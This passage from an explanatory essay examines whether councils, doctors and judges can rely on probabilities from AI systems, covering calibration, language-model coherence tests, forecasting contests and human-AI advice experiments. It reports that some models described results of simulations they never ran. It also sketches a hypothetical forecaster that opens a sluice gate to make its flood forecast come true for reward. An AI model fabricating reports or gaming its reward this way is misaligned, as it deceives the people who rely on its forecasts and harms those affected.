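The council could take its probability from a statistical model trained on past floods instead of from hydrologists. It could also ask a language model, a program trained to predict text that can answer questions in ordinary language. If an expert has to hold the probabilities they give, the councillor needs to know whether such a system holds any probabilities. But she may be able to rely on the system even if it doesn't, as she might rely on a barometer.

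### Four kinds of number a system can produce

Classifiers sort cases into categories, such as photographs of rashes into diagnoses. Many attach a score between 0 and 1 to each category. In a neural network, the last step often rescales the raw outputs so that they are positive and add up to 1. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that the rescaled scores look like probabilities but need not match how often each diagnosis is correct.

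*Decisions* (2025), a chapter of an online textbook, describes how a doctor could harm patients by mistaking a classifier's score for a probability. A mild treatment shortens a patient's life by four years if he has a certain disease and not at all if he doesn't. An intensive treatment does the reverse, and an intermediate one shortens his life by a year either way. The mild treatment is best if the probability of disease is below 25%, the intensive one if it is above 75%, and the intermediate one in between. In a test of one real classifier, scores between 0.5 and 0.75 corresponded to actual frequencies of about 75% to 90%. A doctor who took a score of 0.7 to mean 70% would choose the intermediate treatment when the intensive one was better. If the true figure was 90%, patients would lose about seven months of life on average because of the mistake.

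An analyst can correct such scores by comparing them with outcomes. If 80 of the 100 patients with scores near 0.6 had the disease, she can report 80% instead of 0.6. This calibrated frequency describes a group of patients.

Language models supply two other kinds of number. The first is the probability that a particular token, which is a word or part of a word, will come next in the text. If the council asks whether the river will flood, for example, the model might give "Yes" a probability of 8% as the next token. The second is the figure the model writes when the council asks how confident it is, which may be "15%" for the same question.

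### Whether language models have credences

Researchers who test language models often report that a model is, say, 75% confident of something. Keeling and Street argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) that researchers generally mean this literally. Many want models to be honest about their confidence and recognise that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

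Keeling and Street think language models plausibly have credences, but consider the evidence inconclusive. Researchers have trained a second network that uses a language model's internal activity to predict, better than chance, whether the sentence the language model is processing is true. The language model therefore contains information about truth, but that information need not work like a belief or come in degrees.

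They also doubt that existing methods would measure a model's credences if it had any. One method is to ask the model for its confidence, but the program picks each token by a weighted random draw, so the answer may be 75% on one run and 90% on the next.

Another method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The count depends on temperature, a setting the user controls. With two possible answers, the odds at temperature *T* are the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/*T*. Suppose a model answers "flood" 10% of the time at temperature 1, which is odds of 1 to 9. At temperature 0.5 the odds are 1 to 81, or about 1.2%, and at temperature 2 they are 1 to 3, or 25%. A council using these frequencies would wait at the lowest setting and raise the barriers at the other two. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from the model's training, which is typically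 1, but they still see no established reason why the frequency of an answer should reveal the model's confidence in it.

Researchers can also read the token probabilities directly, but these are probabilities of words, not credences in claims. One might add up the probabilities of "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely", since they all express agreement. But if "Yes" has a probability of 70% and "probably" has 12%, there is no obvious way to combine them into one degree of belief. Rewording the question can also change the probabilities.

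Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a language model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. A belief, unlike something imagined, is defective if it is false. The model's internal states are not defective as long as they predict the text well, even where the text is wrong. If developers then reward the model for truthful answers, truth can become the standard for those states, which makes them beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues propose to derive the strength of these beliefs from token probabilities, an inference that Keeling and Street question.

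Other philosophers require less for belief. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews theories of belief and desire and concludes that, on almost all of them, agents built on language models can have both. On some of those theories, a belief is just a disposition to behave in certain ways. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, criticise attempts to debunk the claim that language models have mental states. The disagreement is largely about what a belief is, so further tests of the models may not end it. But tests can show whether the probabilities a model gives meet the standards for one person's credences.

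### Whether the numbers are coherent

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models with de Finetti's betting argument. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They calculated the largest profit that someone betting against the answers could guarantee. One model gave a small fall 40%, a small rise 38.33%, and one or the other 81.67%, when the last figure should have been 78.33%, the sum of the first two. Someone who bet a third of a unit on each of the two ranges, and a third against the combined range, would gain 0.011 units whatever the stock did.

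The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2% of the amount staked, for GPT-OSS-120B, to about 20%, for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. More coherent models tended to be more accurate, but coherence does not guarantee accuracy. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% would be perfectly coherent.

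Small changes in how the questions were asked had large effects on GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less coherent when the person asking mentioned that her phone battery was at 70%, and almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions about a stock together. Chance explains little of this, because 95% of the model's answers were identical on all five attempts.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar pattern with questions about politics, technology and other events. When they asked the models related questions in separate chats, the answers usually broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers did so in three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma 4's in one.

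They also tested whether models update by Bayes' rule, using invented proteins that the models could not have learned about in training. Models that answered immediately did badly, while those that first worked through the problem in writing came close to the exact answers. In a harder version that requires simulation, models that could not run code sometimes reported results from simulations they had never run. With a tool for running code, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a working simulation and made choices about as good as those of an ideal Bayesian. An earlier study, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), had found that larger and more capable models update more consistently, even when trained only to predict text.

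In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Isaiah Andrews recommends testing a model's coherence within one assigned role, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear that its probabilities in different roles should agree. This is reasonable, but it means a model may not have a single probability for a given event. A councillor who wants to rely on a language model should therefore treat the combination of the model, its settings and a fixed form of question as the expert. She should also ask related questions together, since she cannot consistently adopt answers that contradict each other.

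### Why calibration is not enough

A system with no credences can still pass Value, the preference test for deference, because the test depends only on how useful the councillor expects its probabilities to be to her. She will probably judge that from its record.

It is natural to look for calibration in that record. Suppose 1,000 towns face the council's choice and 30 of them will flood. The table compares two flood models:

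| Model | Forecast | Towns | Floods | Choice at the 5% threshold | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3% | 1,000 | 30 | Wait | £600m |
| Discriminating | 11% | 200 | 22 | Raise the barriers | £200m |
| Discriminating | 1% | 800 | 8 | Wait | £160m |

Both models are perfectly calibrated. The constant model never gives a probability as high as 5%, so every town waits, as it would if the town knew only the regional average. The discriminating model reduces the total cost to £360m.

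The constant model even passes the preference test for a councillor who knows only the regional average, because its probability is the same as hers and she loses nothing by using it. It fails the test for a councillor who has seen a tree jammed under the bridge and thinks a flood is 10% likely, because the model always recommends waiting and she expects to lose by waiting.

A model can also be useful without being fully calibrated. Full calibration is often impractical when there are many possible outcomes, because the data it requires grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. Shengjia Zhao and colleagues proposed a weaker condition, decision calibration, in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021). Roughly, for every decision in a specified set, the model's probabilities must be right on average within each group of cases that leads to the same choice.

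Suppose the discriminating model gave 16% to half of its 200 high-risk towns and 6% to the other half, though 11 towns flooded in each half. Both forecasts would be wrong, but both are above the council's 5% threshold, so towns with the council's costs would still choose correctly. They could also estimate the total number of floods correctly, because the forecasts average 11%. Towns with only £10m at stake have a threshold of 10%, so they would wait if the model gave them 6%. If all 100 towns given 6% were in that position, they would lose £110m to floods to save £100m on barriers. The model is decision-calibrated for the council's choice but not for theirs, so a developer who claims that a model is decision-calibrated should specify which decisions the claim covers.

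The constant model is decision-calibrated for the council's choice too, since 3% of the towns that wait do flood. Decision calibration protects people from acting on misleading numbers, but it doesn't ensure that they learn anything new from the numbers.

### What a prediction set leaves out

Some systems give a set of possible answers instead of a probability. Conformal prediction is a popular way to construct such sets from almost any classifier. Suppose a clinic wants its sets to contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time. It takes 99 past patients with known diagnoses and calculates how badly the classifier's score fitted each one, for instance as 1 minus the score for the correct diagnosis. It then finds the 90th smallest of these misfits. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis whose misfit is no larger than that.

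The method works because, if the new patient is like the others, his misfit is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct diagnosis. The classifier's scores need not be calibrated, though poor scores produce large sets.

Hullman and colleagues explain why this guarantee is less helpful to a decision-maker than it sounds. One set in their paper contains pityriasis rosea (a usually harmless rash), Lyme disease and a lymphoma of the skin. The set doesn't include probabilities, so the doctor can't tell from it whether the lymphoma has a 1% or a 40% chance, which could determine whether to refer the patient urgently. A very cautious doctor can prepare for the worst diagnosis in the set, and a theoretical result supports using sets this way. Other doctors have to supply the missing probabilities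 themselves.

The 90% is also an average over patients, not the probability that a particular set is right. A clinic would reach 90% if its sets were right for 95% of 900 patients with common rashes and 45% of 100 patients with rare ones.

The council would learn almost nothing from a 90% guarantee, because a system that always gave the set "no flood" would be right in 970 of the 1,000 towns. The council's decision depends on whether the probability of a flood is above or below 5%, and a set that may omit the true outcome one time in ten can leave out a flood even when its probability is above 5%.

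### Changed conditions and the broken leg

Calibration and conformal guarantees both depend on new cases resembling old ones. If developers pave the fields upstream, 1% may no longer be the right figure for towns the flood model rated as safe. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from internet searches, is a well-known example of this problem. By early 2013, it was estimating more than twice as many flu-related doctor visits as the American health authorities reported. David Lazer and colleagues suggested in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that changes to Google's search engine were partly responsible.

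Statisticians can adjust for some changes and update a system as its errors accumulate. This works better for daily forecasts than for barriers that a town builds once in fifty years.

Sometimes the decision-maker knows that conditions have changed in only one case. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who has heard that the professor has just broken his leg should disregard the formula.

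Hullman and colleagues note that a model may be calibrated given the information it uses, but the decision-maker needs the probability given that information and whatever else she knows. Suppose the flood model gives her town a 3% chance of flooding, but she sees a tree jammed under the bridge, which she judges to be four times as likely before a flood as otherwise. If the model's inputs don't already reflect the tree, her odds rise from 3:97 to 12:97, a probability of about 11%, and she should raise the barriers.

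Studies since Meehl's have generally found that statistical predictions are more accurate than people's when the people have no extra information. But people can easily think they have found a "broken leg", a special fact that justifies overruling the model, when they haven't. Suppose councillors across the region overrule the model in 40 towns to which it gives a 1% chance of flooding, each time citing some special fact. They spend £40m on barriers, which is worthwhile only if more than two of those towns flood. A regional agency could record every such exception and check afterwards whether the special facts mattered.

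### How AI forecasters compare with people

Metaculus (2026), a platform where people forecast public events, reported in February 2026 that human forecasters still outperformed AI models. It projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

Seven months later, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal Cups for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Among hundreds of entrants, other AIs came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. Questions included the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15m between them.

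The Forecasting Research Institute had already announced in July that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its changing set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "parity" here means the difference between them was not statistically significant, which is weaker evidence than showing that they are equally good. The article's author works with an AI forecasting company, but he too warns against treating tournament wins as strict comparisons, and the Cup's human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world.

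These results are good evidence about questions that resolve within months. The Cup covers about four months, whereas the council's barriers will last for decades. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over AI in forecasting years ahead, although competent AI forecasters are too new for anyone to have tested this rigorously.

Decision-makers also often need to know what will happen *if* they do something. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the Institute believe the systems have improved but still trail the best human forecasters.

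Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Towns that dredge their rivers may flood more often than other towns because only towns at risk dredge. A council considering dredging needs to know what difference it would make, and cannot learn that from how often such towns flood. Deciding whether to raise barriers is simpler because raising them does not change the height of the river.

Where AI forecasts are good enough, their practical advantage is that they are much cheaper and faster than human ones. A forecast from a team of top human forecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. FutureSearch, another AI company, takes about ten minutes and charges a few dollars. A small council that could never afford the human team might reasonably compare the AI's forecast with its own guess rather than with the team's forecast.

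### Authority and opacity

Philosophers disagree about whether a system with a good record is an epistemic authority, a source whose view should largely replace one's own. In *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), Rico Hauswald proposes an account under which AI systems could count as authorities. It is less demanding than the traditional account, in which an authority has beliefs and deliberately passes them on to laypeople. Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. They think a person and such a system can together count as an expert if the person has properly learned to work with it.

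The preference test supports Hauswald's conclusion when the question is narrow and has a long record. Understanding still has practical value, because a hydrologist who understands the subject can notice that the council has asked the wrong question. A statistical model with a fixed list of inputs can't do this, so the councillor should trust it on fewer matters.

Opacity raises a similar issue, because nobody can follow in detail how a large neural network reaches its output. In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend relying on opaque computer simulations if there is independent reason to think them reliable, such as testing and a history of success. Alex John London makes a comparable case for medical AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had good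 evidence that it was effective.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes the best-known counterexample. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model produced readable rules, and according to one of them, asthma *lowered* the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment was saving them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers decided against using their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

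London could reply that the hospital should test the intended use, sending patients home, and not just the predictions. That is the right standard, and a good result would make opacity much less important. But hospitals can't run a trial for every use, and a council can't run one for its barriers. When a model's record covers only past practice, inspecting the model is one of the few ways to discover that it will fail in a new role.

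Another objection concerns the people a decision affects. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021) that doctors may come to have a duty to rely on opaque systems that outperform them, but could then be unable to give patients the reasons they need for an informed choice. Language models can produce an explanation with each forecast, but this may not solve the problem, because it is not well understood when a model's reports about itself reflect what happens inside it. A townsperson can check the explanation as an argument about the river, but shouldn't assume that it describes how the model reached its forecast.

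### Taking a number and handing over the decision

If a system gives the council a probability, the council can weigh it against its own costs. A system that outputs only "flood" or "no flood" has already applied some threshold. If the developer trained it to make as few mistakes as possible, that threshold is 50%, because a missed flood counts as no worse than a false alarm. For the 1,000 towns above, such a system would output "no flood" every time. It would be right in 97% of cases, and the towns would lose £600m. The doctor with three treatments has the same problem, because she can't tell from an output of "disease" whether the probability is 60% or 90%, and the best treatment depends on which it is.

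When a system acts, its objectives matter as much as its probabilities. FutureSearch bets on a prediction market whenever its AI's forecast differs from the market price, and it gained 6% on $100,000 between June and September. Profit is a fairly safe measure of those bets. But a council wants to save money, protect lives and treat neighbourhoods fairly, and it may never have decided how to weigh these aims against each other. If it lets a system operate the barriers, someone has to build those priorities in, or the system will follow whatever its training rewarded.

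Acting can also interfere with forecasting. Suppose a developer rewards a system for accurate flood forecasts, and the council then gives it control of a sluice gate. The system could earn more reward by opening the gate after forecasting a flood. A long record of excellent forecasts would not rule this out, because the system made them before it controlled the gate. The preference test doesn't cover this case either, because it takes only the probabilities from the expert and keeps the decider's own utilities.

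### Who could own the output

Even if a language model can hold a probability, it can't be accountable to the town for a wasted £1m. If anyone is accountable for the probability, it must therefore be a person or an organisation.

The developer can answer for how it built and tested the system, and for a claim such as "about 11% of the towns to which our model gave 11% have flooded". But it usually knows nothing about this river, and the developer of a general language model may never learn that anyone asked about the river. So the developer can't answer for the judgement that this town has an 11% chance of flooding.

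An organisation that deploys the system, such as a national flood agency, is better placed to make that judgement. It can compare forecasts with local records, watch for changed conditions and decide which towns the model suits. If the system is a language model, the agency can also fix the sampling temperature and the wording of the question, both of which affect the answer. If the agency then publishes 11% as its own forecast and commits to defending it, the councillor can treat the figure much as she would treat a hydrologist's.

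The user may be the only person who knows about the tree. If she changes the number because of it, she is responsible for the change. She can also influence a language model without meaning to. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, telling the model that the person asking had a gut feeling of "around 70%" caused one of the largest increases in incoherence. If a councillor mentions her own 2% when she asks about the river, she may affect the answer, so she should not present that answer to the council as an independent forecast.

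Organisations sometimes keep a person in the process mainly to avoid liability for a fully automatic decision. If she has neither the time to examine the system's probability nor the power to change it, her signature doesn't make it her own judgement. She doesn't need to understand the calculation to adopt it as her judgement, provided she knows the system's record on cases like this one, has checked for facts it lacks, and is prepared to explain to the town why she relied on it.

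## Experiments on people who decide with a model's advice

Suppose the council lets a flood model advise but not decide, so the councillor still has to form her own probability. She might catch the model's mistakes or add her own. Researchers study such cases by comparing a person who decides alone, a system that decides alone, and a person who decides after seeing the system's advice. If the advised person does worse than the system alone, requiring her judgement makes the decisions worse, and the experiment can measure by how much.

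### Advised people against the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. If the typical spread is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means that one group's average is 5 points higher than the other's.

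On average, people with AI advice did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is demanding because an organisation can choose the better of the two only if it already knows which is better.

The outcome depended heavily on who was better at the task. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 over people alone. Where the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team found both patterns using the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI:

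| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a councillor who knows little about rivers has the most to gain from a flood model's advice but is the least likely to improve on it.

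The type of task mattered too. When people chose from a fixed list of options, the person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better by 0.19, though this gain might be due to chance.

Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reported 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI advice again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The loss clearly hasn't disappeared, but the confidence intervals for the old and new losses overlap, so this is weak evidence that it has grown.

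Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the estimate of the loss relies on a small part of the evidence. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also excludes preprints, so it probably includes few tests of the most capable systems of 2026.

Experiments in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task had better results on both comparisons. In the new analysis, explanations from the AI were also associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work or provide explanations may differ from the rest in other ways.

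### Comparing people with an ideal decider

Advice can fail because people ignore it when it is good (under-reliance) or follow it when it is bad (over-reliance). A count of these mistakes includes some that people could not have avoided, because they don't know at the time which advice is correct.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decider who has the same information: the case, the AI's recommendation and the answer the person gave before receiving it. The ideal decider also knows how often each answer is right in cases of that kind and follows whichever is more likely to be right.

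In an invented example, a flood model and an official disagree about 100 towns, and in each town one of them is right. The river has not changed in 50 of the towns, and the model is right in 45 of those. The other 50 have new building upstream, and the model is right in only 15 of them. The official follows the model in 40 towns from the first group and 30 from the second, picking the towns at random within each group.

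| Who decides | Times following the model | Right decisions | Bad advice followed | Good advice ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Ideal decider | 50 | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Ideal decider who must follow the model 70 times | 70 | 72 | 19 | 9 |
| Official | 70 | 60 | 25 | 15 |

The official ignores good advice 15 times, but so does the ideal decider, who cannot tell in which changed towns the model happens to be right. The official makes 20 more mistakes than the ideal decider, all from following bad advice.

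The third row shows that even an ideal decider would get eight more towns wrong if she had to follow the model 70 times instead of 50. Guo and colleagues call this part of the official's loss the reliance loss. The other 12 mistakes, which they call the discrimination loss, arise because the official follows the model in the wrong towns. Persuading her to trust the model less often would address only the reliance loss. To avoid the discrimination loss, she has to learn that new building makes the model unreliable.

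Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, online workers answered questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The advised workers did better than either the AI or people working alone, but explanations of the AI's answers did not help them further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that the workers did follow the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions did.

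In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from also consulting the participants. The experiment was therefore unlikely to show a benefit from combining the two. In the third experiment, participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and they did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no. This modestly supports asking people for a probability before asking for a decision.

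The ideal decider's score is hard to estimate when every case is different, because a method tested on the same cases it learned from will get too high a score. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a coarser method designed to avoid this problem, which makes the results more credible, though the exact size of the losses is still uncertain.

### How radiologists combined an AI's probability with their own

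*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They saw each X-ray by itself, with an AI's probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. They gave a probability for each condition and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, so the results may not apply to newer systems.

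Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the answers with those of five experienced specialists, and counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability was above 50%.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet its advice did not significantly improve their accuracy on average, although they moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. The clinical history, which the AI never saw, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' answers. The specialists had seen the histories too, but the result still suggests that radiologists have useful information that the AI lacks.

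To find out why the advice did not help, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two added weights:

log(new odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

A radiologist who updates correctly has *b* and *d* both equal to 1. In the version that best fitted the data, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI's prediction much less weight than their own view. Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 20% likely, and the AI's prediction is six times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. Her odds should rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%. With the estimated weights, she reaches only about 32%.

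A radiologist who gives good advice too little weight loses some of its benefit, but she still ends up closer to the correct probability than she started. Underweighting therefore can't explain why the AI's advice made radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain. The advice helped when the AI was almost sure that a condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute the harm to a second mistake. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own view, although both came from the same X-ray. In a hypothetical case, 15% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and puts the probability at 70%, and the AI gives 30%. If she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she raises her estimate, because 30% is higher than 15%. But she should lower it, because the AI analyzed the same image and would probably have given a higher figure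 if the shadow were as strong a sign of the condition as she thinks.

The experiment's results fit this account. The table divides the radiologists' assessments by what happens if they treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence:

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the specialists' answer |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but no further than it should | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
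| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighted by their shares, the gains and losses almost cancel.

These are averages, but 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's advice. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with better-calibrated beliefs about their own accuracy gained more from AI. Training might therefore help, but Agarwal and colleagues did not test it in their experiment.

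### What it costs to have a doctor judge every case

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated how a hospital should divide the work for one condition, valuing a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For each X-ray, the hospital could use the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

If missing the condition costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case alone. If it costs so much that the radiologist's time hardly matters, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists who updated perfectly on the prediction should see it in far more cases. Those in the experiment did not, so a hospital would usually do better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to combine them.

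Under this arrangement, the AI would decide about half the cases without any doctor forming a probability, and the hospital's decisions would agree with the specialists' more often than if a radiologist read every X-ray. So requiring a doctor to form her own probability in every case would take more time and make diagnoses less accurate here.

A hospital might accept that drawback so that every patient has a doctor who can explain the diagnosis and take responsibility for it. It could instead let the AI decide some cases and take responsibility for the rule that assigns them. The experiment measures how accurate each arrangement is and how long it takes, but it doesn't show whether the doctor or the hospital should be held responsible.

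### Climate negotiators and forecasts nobody can check yet

Policymakers may also give forecasts less weight than their own views. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* describes an experiment in which researchers interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations.

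The researchers first asked each participant how likely global warming by 2100 was to fall in each of four ranges. They then showed participants a summary of climate models' forecasts, based on the emissions cuts countries had pledged, and asked for the probabilities again. They randomly assigned each participant one of three formats for the summary.

The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own earlier beliefs. For example, a negotiator who started at 20% for one of the ranges, when the models' forecasts implied 60%, would end up below 40%. Participants moved further toward the forecasts when the summary showed the individual models' estimates as well as the statistical range.

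The researchers repeated the experiment with European business students, who started from similar probabilities. The students ended up closer to the models' forecasts, and the format made no difference to them. Testing the formats only on students would have led to the wrong conclusion that showing individual models was pointless.

It is less clear that the policymakers made a mistake. Nobody can yet compare their answers with the temperature in 2100, and the study has no equivalent of the panel of specialists. Many of them had probably seen similar forecasts, in which case their first answers already reflected some of the same evidence. They also had reason to distrust the models' range, as the IPCC did.

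However, if they had discounted the forecasts only for these reasons, the format should have mattered less. Individual estimates can show things that a range does not, such as whether most models agree and a few are far from the rest. But part of the difference probably came from how vivid or familiar the format was.

### Judges and a score for the risk of release

Researchers running experiments in real courts have a different problem, because they can't see what would have happened if a judge had decided otherwise. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) presented what its authors believe was the first randomised trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person without payment or require cash bail.

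In randomly selected cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The recommendation is more than a prediction because the formula also reflects how much risk the county will tolerate.

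Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 25% when the judge had, so the advice had some influence.

To judge whether the influence was good, Ben-Michael and colleagues considered two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who goes on to offend, and requiring bail from someone who would not have offended if released without it. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But because the cases that came with the assessment were chosen at random, the cases with and without it should contain the same proportion of people who would not offend.

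Suppose each group has 1,000 people. Without the assessment, the judge releases 600 people who do not offend and 100 who do. With it, the judge releases 620 and 120. Nobody knows how many people in each group would not offend if released, but the number is the same in both, so the judge must have required needless bail from 20 fewer people with the assessment. The judge also released 20 more people who offended, so the total number of mistakes is the same.

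In the real data, the assessment did not significantly change the judge's overall rate of mistakes. Always following its recommendation would have led to more mistakes about missed court dates and violent crime than the judge made, mainly by requiring bail from too many people who would not have offended. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that a large language model would have done worse than the judge, though models have improved a great deal since 2024. Unlike the average radiologist, this judge did better than the system giving the advice.

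Counting both kinds of mistake equally is a value judgement. If needless bail is twice as bad as releasing someone who offends, the judge in the illustration does better with the assessment, because 20 fewer cases of needless bail outweigh 20 more offences. If the weights are reversed, the judge does better without the assessment.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studied this dependence on values in a similar trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases. Judges there were harsher than the assessment. In 52.7% of the cases decided without it, the judge required cash bail although the assessment favoured release, compared with 46.1% of the cases decided with it.

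Imai and colleagues then varied how much harm they assigned to cash bail and to crimes committed after it. They also varied a "regret" penalty, which applied when the other decision would have avoided a bad outcome or unnecessary bail. As the harm assigned to bail rose, judges with the assessment did better than judges without it over a wider range of the other values. For some combinations of values, the data did not clearly show which group did better.

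Imai and colleagues also argue that a risk score gives a judge only part of the information needed to decide on bail. Two people who each have a 30% chance of being rearrested if released without bail would get the same score, even if bail would reduce the first person's chance to 10% and leave the second's unchanged. Imai and colleagues therefore propose scores that take account of what would happen under each decision.

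This requires a stronger assumption than the Wisconsin analysis, namely that among cases with the same recorded information, the judge's choice was unrelated to how the person would have behaved. This assumption is more plausible in Utah than in most courts, because judges decided from paper files without a hearing and the researchers obtained those files. However, the researchers still had to rely on a statistical model to summarise the police officers' written accounts.

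A county can use such a trial to find out whether its judges should see the assessment, but only after it has decided how bad it is to require bail from someone who would not have offended. A larger trial would narrow the range of values for which the answer is unclear. It would not settle which values the county should choose, or whether the judge or the county should have to defend them to the people affected.

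## What the law says about relying on experts, ratings and scores

Legislatures and courts have set rules on who is responsible for a decision based on an expert's or a computer's number, and these rules depend on who is deciding. Delaware protects company directors who rely on carefully chosen experts, while the European Union forbids banks from relying mechanically on credit ratings. Newer rules cover loans, prison sentences and dismissals that depend on a computer's score, and most require a person to take part in the decision.

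### Directors who rely on an expert

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. Under Section 141(e) of the state's corporation law, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on an expert. According to *Experts and the Defense of Reliance in Delaware Corporate Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), the directors must also believe that the advice is within the expert's professional competence, and the expert must have been selected with reasonable care.

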